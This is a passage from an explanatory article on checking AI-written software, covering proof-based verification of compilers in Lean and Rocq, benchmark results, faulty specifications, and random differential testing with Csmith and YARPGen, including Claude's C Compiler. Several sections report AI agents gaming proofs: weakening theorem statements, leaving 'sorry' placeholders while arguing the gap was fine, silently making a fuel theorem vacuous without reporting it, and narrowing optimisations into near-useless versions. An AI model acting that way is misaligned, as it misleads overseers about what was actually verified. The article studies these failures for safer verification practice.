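These parts make up about 5% of all the Lean code, but about 27% of the 7,191 lines that are not theorems. The 27% figure is the fairer measure of how much reading is left, because an unproved compiler would have no theorems to read. Someone also has to read the statements of the main theorems, which Rinard doesn't count separately.

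Rinard scanned the unverified parts without attempting a rigorous audit and judged them "broadly plausibly correct". They include a parser and a printer, the kinds of components in which other researchers had found many of CompCert's faults. The semantics matter even more, because if the agent had misdefined an operation there, the compiler could have implemented the wrong definition perfectly and every theorem would still have been true. Axon also depends on Lean, the assembler, the linker, the operating system and the processor.

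### What tests, certificates and proofs caught

Rinard gives examples of the faults that each technique exposed:

| Caught by | Fault |
|---|---|
| Tests | The code for remainders overwrote a number that it still needed |
| Tests | The check on array positions branched on a register that did not contain the result of the check |
| Tests | The compiler kept values in register x18, which macOS reserves |
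| Certificates | An optimisation assumed that a variable set to a constant in a loop always had that value there |
| Certificates | After removing an unused assignment, the compiler issued a certificate that treated it as still in force |
| Proofs | Copying a floating-point variable from memory to a register produced no code |
| Proofs | The compiler overlooked variables in true-or-false expressions when it assigned storage |
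| Proofs | Two register names could refer to the same physical register |

The remainder bug shows why tests were useful even for code that the agent later proved correct. To find the remainder of 17 divided by 5, the program first calculates the quotient, 3, and then 17 − 3 × 5 = 2. If the quotient overwrites the 17, the answer becomes 3 − 3 × 5 = −12. Almost any test of remainders would expose this, and the agent could write and run tests quickly. A failed proof would also have exposed the bug, but later and with more effort. The proofs caught faults that occurred in less common circumstances, such as a copy between two variables when one was in memory and the other in a register.

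The faulty assumption about loops did little harm. When a loop set the same variable to several constants, the checker rejected the certificate and Axon discarded the optimisation. In loops that set the variable only once, the optimisation was correct and Axon could use it.

Axon's model describes the ARM processor, which treats register x18 like any other. The rule against using x18 comes from macOS, so it had no obvious place in the model, and Rinard notes that a proof can easily miss it. A test found the fault when an Axon program and a reference version of it gave different results. The agent then added an explicit check that bars x18 and two other reserved registers.

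The finished compiler still has one mismatch with real processors. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only at the end, but Axon's definitions of this operation round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If a computer kept only two significant digits, the two methods would give different answers for 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. The exact product is 1.21. Rounding it to 1.2 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.01. The proof succeeds because the definitions of the language and the machine contain the same simplification, but a real processor can produce a slightly different number.

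CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also had a gap, but the assembler rejected the faulty instruction. An assembler would not reject x18 or the combined multiplication and addition. Errors like these in the model of the machine can be found only by running the compiled code on the real machine, so a proved compiler still needs tests.

### How agents made their proofs easier

The agent spent most of its time finding proofs, and it usually implemented Axon's new features well before proving them correct. When a proof became difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions to the statement, or left part of the proof as `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. It also argued that the gap was acceptable. Rinard thinks clearer prompts might have made it more persistent.

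*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had spent several months on the proof for a similar stage, which she gave the agent as a template. The agent wrote 7,783 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours. She guided it in ordinary language and repaired two commands near the end of one file by hand.

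She also wanted to prove that if a source program runs forever, so does its translation. The usual method gives each program a limited number of steps, called fuel, and shows that if the source program uses up its fuel, the translation uses up at least as much. That fails here because the translation can take fewer steps than the source, for example two instead of three. The agent found this obstacle but didn't report it. Instead, it removed the lower limit from the statement and set the translation's fuel to zero. Every program given zero fuel runs out immediately, so the altered statement would have been true of any translation.

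Rocq accepted the altered statement, and the change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem. Paraskevopoulou calls this the most concerning behaviour she saw, and concludes that people must carefully review both the statements and the proofs. In a later essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), she writes that once the arrangement is finished, a user would have to trust only the specification and the proof checker. These views are compatible if someone settles the main theorem in advance, because an agent that weakens an intermediate statement then can't complete the final proof.

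Software can enforce this. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs. Before the service returns a result, a separate program confirms that the user's statements and every definition they depend on are unchanged. The program also rejects `sorry` and any axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) other than three standard ones, then has the kernel recheck the proof.

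The number of tasks counted as solved depends on which axioms a proof may use. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved 100 proof tasks from software repositories under the benchmark's own rules. Excluding solutions that relied on disallowed axioms reduced the total to 96. With the same exclusion, the total was 89 when the model ran at its low-effort setting.

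No such tool would have caught the shortcuts in Rinard's next experiment. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had an agent add three optimisations to Axon in two versions. Each optimisation issued a certificate for every change it made in one version, while in the other the agent proved the optimisation itself correct.

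| Optimisation | Agent's time, certificates | Agent's time, full proof | Lines added for the full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 4,348 |
| Also remove unused assignments | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 8,158 |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 6,131 |

Full proofs took 8 to 20 times as long. The ratio drops to about four when it includes the work on the shared certificate checker, which also had to be proved correct.

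The agent repeatedly narrowed the optimisations to make the proofs easier. At first it replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of removing them. One version of the second optimisation handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment. The agent also chose slow methods that were easier to reason about. When Rinard had it replace one of them, that part of the analysis ran 137 times faster on average.

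All these versions could satisfy the correctness theorem, because even an optimisation that changes nothing preserves a program's meaning. Rinard concludes that formal specifications and proofs remove the need to audit the code, and he did not audit it. But he typed 117 short prompts for the fully proved versions, and most of the restrictions were removed only at his direction. A supervisor who knew less about compilers might have accepted an optimisation that was correct but nearly useless.

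### Success rates when the specification is given

Finding proofs for short functions has become much easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for proving Rust programs correct) and 82% in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver finds much of the proof.

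Results in Lean have since improved greatly. The table includes Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks that was part of the 2025 test. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the original result for Verina.

| Date | Tasks | What the model had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Verina | Program and proof | 25.4% solved by at least one of nine models |
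| August 2026 | Verina | Program and proof | 74.6% |
| November 2026 | Verina | Proof only | 188 of 189 |
| November 2026 | AlgoVeri | Program and proof | 77 of 77 |
| November 2026 | NTP4VC | Proof only | 585 of 600 |

The August result comes from *P³* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 planned the program and the proof together. Without that method, the model solved 68.8%. The November results are from Ganguly and colleagues, who used a publicly downloadable model with no special training for these tasks. The average cost at list prices was under ten cents a task, including failed attempts.

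Their system also proved that ten of the remaining statements were false. The theorem in Verina's last unsolved task, for example, left out a necessary condition. Only six of the 866 tasks stayed undecided. These results show that once somebody has supplied a specification for a small component, a proof can cost less than a minute of a reviewer's time. Verina and AlgoVeri consist of single textbook functions, so the results don't show that a model could do the same for a large application.

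### How often specifications are wrong

People make mistakes in specifications even for short functions. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems with English descriptions and human-written reference specifications. They found that the reference specification was wrong in 80 of the problems. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all these findings.

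Many of the mistakes came from translating a correct idea into Lean. In 15 problems, the author wrote "and" where "if … then" was needed. For example, this mistake would turn "if the list is not empty, then the result is its largest item" into "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest item". No program can meet this requirement for an empty list, so any attempt at a proof fails, which may lead somebody to look for the reason. In 21 other problems, the author misread the English description.

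A specification that demands too little does not make a proof fail. When three agents tried to prove programs correct against the reference specifications, their attempts exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. The agents completed proofs for most of the other faulty ones. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 did this for 34 problems with wrong specifications, the one based on GPT-5.4 for 33, and the one based on Kimi K2.5 for 24.

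Comparing two specifications exposed more mistakes. CLEVER requires a model to write its own specification from the English description and prove it equivalent to the reference. If the comparison fails, someone has a reason to check both. However, CLEVER also counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either, and Claude produced two of these meaningless matches.

Claude's own specifications were better than the references. When Claude had some written guidance, 157 of its 161 specifications were reasonable readings of the problem descriptions. The agents themselves made this judgment, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. In 13 problems, the reference was sound but Claude had chosen a different, equally defensible reading. A stronger model can avoid mistakes in Lean, but it can't tell from an ambiguous sentence which reading the author meant.

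### Faults in a program that had passed the checker

One AI-written program with proofs has since had an independent test. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean with little human guidance. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. The main theorem, in simplified form, is:

```
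for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte, and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The agent chose the one-gigabyte limit without being asked, because it was enough to complete the proof. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The theorem alone would also hold for a program that copied the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing. The Lean version has further proofs about the stages of compression, and it passed zlib's existing tests. But this theorem doesn't determine what happens when the program decompresses a file it did not create.

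In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer removed the proofs and documentation from the code and gave it to a Claude agent to attack. The agent fuzzed the code, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

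One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A 156-byte file could declare that its contents took up several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then read far more data into that space than it could hold, which could overwrite other parts of memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works, so the runtime belongs to the trusted base.

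The kernel is also part of the trusted base. According to its release notes from July 2026, Lean 4.32.2 fixed a bug that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement, even a false one. The separate checking program that Eureka uses did not prevent this. One defence is to check each proof with several independently written kernels, and Lean's slides from June 2026 list three besides the original. One of these, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Both bugs now have fixes. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug, so the danger comes mainly from a person or model searching for one.

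### Whether specifications are easier to get right than programs

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, and he considers this progress. The proof for the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line of code, and writing a specification is far quicker. He expects models to help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Some subtleties may get lost, but he calls this "a manageable risk". Claude's results on CLEVER support his view for short functions.

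Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, is less optimistic about specifications. In *AI for software engineering* (2025), he argues that writing formal requirements is as hard as writing programs, though in a different way. This doesn't contradict Kleppmann, who compares the specification with a proof written by hand, but Meyer's comparison is more useful to a team deciding whether to read the specification instead of the code. Axon is a favourable case, because about 200 lines define the source language and the compiler is many times longer. In payroll or insurance software, the exact rules might be nearly as long as the program.

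Meyer still wants proofs, because small error rates add up. If each of 1,000 modules has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole system has a 37% chance. He recommends writing a little of the specification and a little of the program, trying to prove that they agree, and correcting whichever is wrong. Models can propose both, but he warns that they can hallucinate specifications as well as code. A proof tool catches disagreements between the two. If both contain the same misreading of the request, the proof will succeed, so Meyer's method also needs human judgement.

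De Moura expects specification to become the core of software engineering, and he suggests a way to make it easier. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining item. People can run it on a few lists, so they would soon notice if it always returned nothing. The model then writes a faster version and proves that the two are equivalent. The slow program also provides the exact source that translation validation needs.

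De Moura goes too far when he writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". That is true only if the statement being proved is fixed and the checker is sound, and the agents that Rinard and Paraskevopoulou supervised changed the statements. He does recognise that somebody has to decide what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. A formal specification records that decision so that others can examine it.

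For the password reset, a team could specify that each link works only once and expires after an hour. A model could prove that its program obeys both rules, so nobody would need to read the code to check them. But if the team forgot to require that the page hide whether an address has an account, the proof would still succeed for a page that revealed this. Someone reading the code might notice the message "no account with this address" and realise that a rule was missing.

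## Random differential testing of compilers

A proof requires someone to write down exactly what counts as correct. Random differential testing can find faults without that step, because a disagreement between compilers is enough to reveal one. It is much better at showing that a compiler is wrong than that it is right.

### How the method works

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave the method its name. He tested C compilers at the computer company Digital, where the hardest part was judging the results. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, and working it out by hand means repeating the computer's steps one by one. With several compilers, a tester only has to notice that one answer differs. The method works like this:

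1. A generator writes a random program that is valid and has only one correct output.
2. Several compilers translate it, or one compiler translates it at several optimisation levels.
3. A script runs the translated programs and compares their outputs.
4. If the outputs differ, at least one translation is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one in the minority is the suspect.
5. Another tool shrinks the program for as long as the outputs still differ.
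6. A person checks the short version and reports the bug.

The first step, generating useful test programs, is the hardest. McKeeman describes seven levels of test, starting with random characters, which rarely get past the part of a compiler that splits text into words. Grammatically correct programs get further, and they revealed that one compiler wrongly rejected the expression `1 == 1 == 1`. But most of these programs don't compile, because they use undeclared variables or mix incompatible types. Some programs ran and produced outputs worth comparing only after the generator also followed the language's rules for variables and types.

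Shrinking matters because no developer wants to study hundreds of lines of random code. McKeeman's tool tried 23 kinds of edit, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each edit that preserved the fault. It typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

McKeeman writes that the developers typically answered these bug reports with "Nobody would do that". He concedes that a team with a long list of customer complaints has little use for a tool that makes the list longer.

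### How Csmith writes programs with only one right answer

The random program must not contain undefined behaviour, or a difference between compilers proves nothing. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, give this example:

```
void foo(int x) {
    if (x * x < 0) printf("Overflow!\n");
}
```

The square of 1,000,000 is too large for an `int`, and GCC 7.5.0 produces two different but correct translations of the function. Without optimisation, the result wraps around to a negative number and the program prints the message. With optimisation, GCC assumes that overflow never happens and that a square is therefore never negative, so it removes the test and the program prints nothing.

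The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several results, as with the order of the two calls in `a() + b()`. Csmith, Yang and colleagues' generator, has to avoid them all or make sure that the compiler's choice doesn't affect the output. Most of its 40,000 lines of code are there to do this.

| Danger | What Csmith does |
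|---|---|
| A signed sum or product overflows | Puts the operation inside a small function that checks the numbers first |
| The program reads a variable that has no value yet | Gives variables a value where it declares them, and forbids jumps past that point |
| An array position is out of range | Limits loop counters, or uses the remainder after division by the array's length |
| A pointer refers to a variable that no longer exists | Tracks where every pointer may point, and never uses an invalid one |
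| The result depends on which part of an expression runs first | Tracks what each part reads and writes, and discards code that conflicts |

Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If a compiler gets one of those values wrong, the checksum will almost certainly change. About 10% of the programs seem never to finish, so the testers set a time limit.

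The shrinking step can reintroduce these dangers. If the tool deletes the line that gives a variable its value, the outputs may still differ, but neither compiler is at fault. Yang and colleagues used compiler warnings, checking tools and manual work to remove such cases.

### What Csmith found

The bug in Ubuntu's version of GCC, which Regehr described on his blog, is one of the simplest examples:

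```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

C converts both values to `int` before comparing them, so the function should return 0, but Ubuntu's GCC returned 1 at every optimisation level. That would be correct if `y` were −1, which the bits of 255 represent in a signed byte. Ubuntu's developers had modified GCC heavily, and the original version did not have the bug. Experience with one build of a compiler is therefore weaker evidence about another build with the same name and version number.

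Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. CompCert's miscompilations came from its front end, which had not been proved correct. Each commercial compiler crashed and miscompiled programs within a few hours. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

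Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs also affected code compiled with optimisation off. Switching optimisation off, as MTU did with its old compiler, therefore reduces the risk of faulty code but doesn't eliminate it.

The most common cause was a faulty safety check. Before a compiler simplifies an expression, it checks that the simplification is valid in that case. For example, LLVM can shorten "x equals A or x is less than B" to "x is less than B" if A is less than B. One version applied this rule to

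```
(x == 0) || (x < -3)
```

and kept only `x < -3`. When x is 0, the original is true and the shortened version is false. LLVM had checked whether 0 is less than −3, but it compared the two as unsigned numbers, and the bits of −3 then stand for 4,294,967,293.

Majority voting would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, and it would miss the mistake entirely if all of them did. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs shared a substantial number of errors. They suggest that compilers make different mistakes because most of the bugs are in stages that work on a compiler's internal form of the program, which differs from compiler to compiler.

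Csmith's success also casts doubt on line coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, as a measure of testing. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests raised line coverage of GCC from 75.13% to only 75.58%. Yang and colleagues had expected a larger increase, and they suspect that line coverage is too shallow a measure. Tests can run a faulty line many times without using the values that make it fail.

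### Why a generator stops finding bugs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes a way to make new compiler tests from existing programs. The tool, Orion, runs a program on a given input, notes which lines never execute, and deletes some of them at random. The shorter program must give the same output for that input, so its output can be checked against the original's using only one compiler.

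One of their starting programs came from GCC's own tests. It stores ten values, passes them to a function, and stops with an error if any has changed:

```
if (x.c != 10) abort();
if (x.d != 20) abort();
...
```

No value changes, so none of the ten `abort` calls ever runs. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, compiled this original program correctly. Orion deleted five of the calls, which made the function small enough for Clang to copy it into the place that called it. One optimisation then combined several one-byte values into a single four-byte read, and another wrongly treated this as an invalid read and left out instructions that set the values.

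In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which made the compiled program behave wrongly. All but four of their 195 reports came from variants of programs generated by Csmith. None of those programs had revealed a bug in its original form, but deleting a few unused lines exposed one. Orion could change only code that didn't run, until *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016) extended the method to code that did.

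Csmith's safety measures also restrict what it can test. If every addition is inside a checking function, the test programs may never contain the plain arithmetic that triggers some of the compiler's optimisations. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator that needs no such functions. YARPGen calculates the value of each expression as it writes the program. If `a + b` would overflow, it writes `a - b` instead.

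YARPGen also changes its settings from one program to the next. In one program, 85% of the variables might be single bytes, and in the next only 3%. Without such changes, random programs can differ in every detail and still be much alike. In a test with nine known LLVM crashes, YARPGen triggered four of them only when it varied the style of its code in such ways.

| Generator | New bugs reported | What it could do that earlier ones could not |
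|---|---|---|
| Csmith | Over 325 | Write complex C programs that reliably have one meaning |
| Orion | 147 | Alter a program without changing its output |
| YARPGen | 221 | Write arithmetic without a check around each operation |
| CsmithEdge | 7 miscompilations | Leave out some of Csmith's precautions, and check for undefined behaviour afterwards |
| YARPGen, second version | 122 | Write the kinds of loop that compilers try to speed up |

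The last row comes from *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2023). The first version of YARPGen generated no loops except through an experimental feature, so it could reveal almost nothing about how compilers handle them, however long it ran. The second version also found two bugs in Alive2, the tool that checks LLVM's translations. The new YARPGen can compute the correct output of its test programs itself, which is essential for Intel's ISPC language because ISPC has only one compiler, with no other to compare it against.

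In July 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight and found no crashes or miscompilations. Even-Mendoza and colleagues quote this as a sign that a compiler can become "immune" to a generator. They also tested recent versions of GCC and LLVM thoroughly with ordinary Csmith and found no bugs, while their modified version of Csmith found five miscompilations in GCC and one in LLVM. The 2020 YARPGen paper concludes that generators stop finding bugs because of their biases, not because the compiler has none left. A test run that finds no bugs is therefore evidence only about the kinds of program the generator is likely to produce.

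Researchers are still looking for compiler bugs. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) proposes another way to test the optimising stages, which earlier studies found to be the most error-prone part of GCC and LLVM.

### Whether the bugs affect real software

McKeeman's developers had a reasonable objection, since nobody writes programs like the ones Csmith generates. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this objection on 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing had found 27 of them, users had reported 10, and a verification tool called Alive had led to the other 8.

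For each bug, the researchers compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system twice, once with the buggy compiler and once with the fixed one. The packages contained more than 10 million lines of code in total. When the two compiled versions of a package differed, the researchers ran the package's own tests on both.

| Source of the bugs | Bugs | Bugs that changed at least one package | Share of compilations changed | Test failures |
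|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 27 | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| Users' reports | 10 | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 7% | 0 |

Even the most widespread bug, which changed 202 packages, caused no test to fail. The two test failures were in the command shell zsh and the database leveldb. The researchers also tried SQLite, a database with unusually thorough tests. One randomly found bug made a SQLite test fail, but the miscompiled code was in the program that runs the tests, not in SQLite.

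These numbers probably understate the harm, because the tests ran a median of 47% of the statements in the 39 packages where the researchers could measure coverage, and the study did not consider effects on security. But when the researchers examined a sample of the changed machine code by hand, they found that some of the changes made no difference to what the program did, and the others would have mattered only in very specific circumstances.

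Bugs that users reported did no more damage to other people's programs than bugs found by random testing. A bug that a user reports has affected one real program, but other programs may never trigger it. Some randomly found bugs do reach users. About 10% of the LLVM bugs that Livinskii and colleagues reported in 2020 also turned up independently in projects such as the browser Chromium and the office software LibreOffice.

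The study helps explain how programmers could be right to trust compilers that contained hundreds of undiscovered bugs, since those bugs rarely change what ordinary programs do. But for safety-critical software, where a single miscompilation could kill someone, Marcozzi and colleagues consider intensive random testing of the compiler a fundamental requirement.

### What a run without failures proves

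Suppose a compiler fails on a fraction p of the programs that a generator writes. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, a tester can ask which p would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05     which gives     p ≈ 3/n
```

If all n tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 200,000 tests, that limit is 0.0015%, or about one failure in 67,000 programs.

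That leaves room for many bugs. Livinskii and colleagues observed that bugs differ enormously in how often random programs trigger them. One might appear in 1% of tests, another in 0.01% and a third in 0.0001%. The chance of missing such a bug in 200,000 tests depends heavily on its frequency:

| Share of test programs that trigger the bug | Chance that 200,000 tests all miss it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 1 in 500 million |
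| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 14% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 82% |

The limit of 3/n applies only to programs drawn the same way as the tests. When Yang and colleagues described Csmith, it did not generate floating-point arithmetic, so 200,000 tests without a failure would have given no limit for a weather forecasting program. A real program may also use a faulty feature far more often than random programs do. The limit also holds only if the comparison catches every failure. If a test fails and someone repairs the compiler, the count for the repaired version starts again from zero.

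The same rule applies to systems that run continuously, except that engineers count hours instead of programs. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 computers at once would reduce that to 34 years, but the team would have to start again after any change to the software.

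Butler and Finelli (1993) made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also concluded that models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix faults still require excessive testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without one. To be confident about a billion hours, the tester would need strong evidence from another source, such as a proof.

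Running several separately written programs side by side could solve the problem if their failures were independent. Two programs that each failed on one input in 100,000 would then both fail on only one input in 10 billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume such independence, and that experiments can't confirm it at the levels of reliability that aircraft need. The unrelated compilers in the Csmith tests never shared a wrong answer, but this shows only that shared errors were rare among the programs Csmith generated.

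Testing can show that software meets less demanding targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. For example, to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a team needs 30,000 hours without a failure. A hundred computers can run that many hours in under two weeks, provided the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use.

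## Testing AI-written programs against an independent standard

Random differential testing suits compilers because several of them implement the same language. Engineers can test an AI-written program the same way if another program already does the same job. This was possible in 2026 for a C compiler that Claude wrote from scratch and for Claude's translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Most new software has no such counterpart. A team can instead have several models write the same program and compare the results, but this won't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

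### Claude's C Compiler and the tests it passed

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Each ran in a loop, claiming a task by writing a small file and then merging its work with the others'. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and scripts around the agents, because an agent working alone will solve the wrong problem if its tests are faulty.

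This arrangement stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC as an oracle. A script used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's C Compiler (CCC) to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it failed, the script could narrow down the fault by switching some of those files to GCC and trying again. Each agent could then work on a different file.

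CCC passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, Anthropic's description of the project, reports that when compiled with CCC, the database PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests and the video software FFmpeg passed 7,331 checks. CCC could also build a version of Linux that started on three families of processor, although it needed GCC for some of the start-up code on Intel and AMD machines. A person wrote only one paragraph of the description, advising against using the compiler and warning, "None of it has been validated for correctness."

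*An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026) reports that CCC worked well on small, correct programs but was very poor at detecting errors in incorrect ones. At least one of its optimisations did nothing, although the code for it was there, so someone who only read the code might have believed that it worked.

### What random programs revealed

Regehr (2026) became curious about CCC after seeing test results on GitHub from Csmith and YARPGen, random program generators his group had developed. CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Faults this common are easy to find. If 5% of programs trigger a miscompilation, the chance that 100 tests all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The conventional test suites missed these faults partly because the agents had kept working until nearly all of those tests passed, which left mostly faults that the suites could not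 detect.

Regehr ran YARPGen on CCC, shrank each program that failed to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's agent Codex to repair the compiler. He gave Codex no guidance except the short programs and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM, to compare against. One of the programs depended on this calculation:

```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The answer should be 1,119,164,001, but CCC's translation got it wrong. The value of `a` is too large for a signed 32-bit number, and one of the faults that Codex repaired was in the code for dividing by a constant, which wrongly assumed that such values would fit. Codex's summaries describe ten other faults, including these:

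| Operation | What CCC got wrong |
|---|---|
| Negating an unsigned constant | As an unsigned 32-bit number, −8 becomes 4,294,967,288, but CCC could treat it as −8 |
| Converting a number to a smaller type | 256 becomes 0 in a single byte, but CCC assumed that a conversion never changes a value when it worked out which branch a program would take |
| Combining a comparison with a branch | CCC could make the branch follow the comparison even if the program had since loaded a different value for the branch to test |

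After 11 repairs, Regehr ran about 200,000 YARPGen programs overnight and found no miscompilations. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs, also without a failure. Codex had gone badly wrong only once, when a shrunken program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct output to match. Regehr noticed this and discarded the repair. He doesn't know whether the other repairs are good beyond passing the tests, and he didn't try to understand the compiler's code.

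By the 3/n rule, each clean run puts the failure rate below about one in 67,000 for programs from that generator. The runs give little evidence about the rest of C. For example, C programmers use the keyword `_Atomic` to mark data that several threads share, but CCC reads the keyword and ignores it, according to Anthropic's list of limitations. Random programs that run in a single thread can't expose this. They also can't test how CCC handles incorrect programs, where Jones found it weakest, because both generators are designed to produce only valid ones.

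### Why mature compilers don't have these faults

Regehr calls the faults "surface-level bugs", the kind a programmer would make after failing to read the C standard closely. Ten of the 11 concern the size of an integer or whether it can be negative. Nearly every C program depends on those rules, so users of a popular compiler would soon notice if it broke them. Regehr doesn't think his group ever found such a bug in GCC. They found perhaps one or two in Clang, which they began testing very early. The bug he once reported in Ubuntu's GCC looks similar, but the original GCC did not have it.

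In mature compilers, random testing finds most bugs in the optimisers. According to Codex's summaries, seven of CCC's 11 faults were also in optimisation code, but the mistakes in CCC were more elementary. CCC hardly optimises at all, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's does with optimisation off. A compiler that attempted more optimisation would have more ways to go wrong.

The contrast also depends on the choice of mature compiler. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a test of ptxas, the NVIDIA program that produces machine code for the company's graphics processors. A random tester built with help from AI agents had found 40 miscompiled programs after three days and about 80 a week later. Some probably had the same underlying cause, but many could be reduced to fairly ordinary-looking instructions. GCC and LLVM have had far more public testing but still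 contain many undiscovered bugs, according to Chopra, Li and colleagues.

Regehr considers CCC impressive, but not even a useful prototype by the standards of people who work on production compilers. He had not assumed that a few repairs would be enough, because Claude might have built a compiler too specialised for its original tests to ever handle C in general. But a C compiler is also a favourable case, because many C compilers were available as training data and two excellent ones as references.

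### Taking away the freedom to do a bad job

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) argues that Claude would not have left the miscompilation bugs he reports in CCC if Csmith and YARPGen had been part of its testing loop. He gives the number of these bugs as 34, compared with 11 in his earlier post, and doesn't explain the difference. Only the 11 have published repairs.

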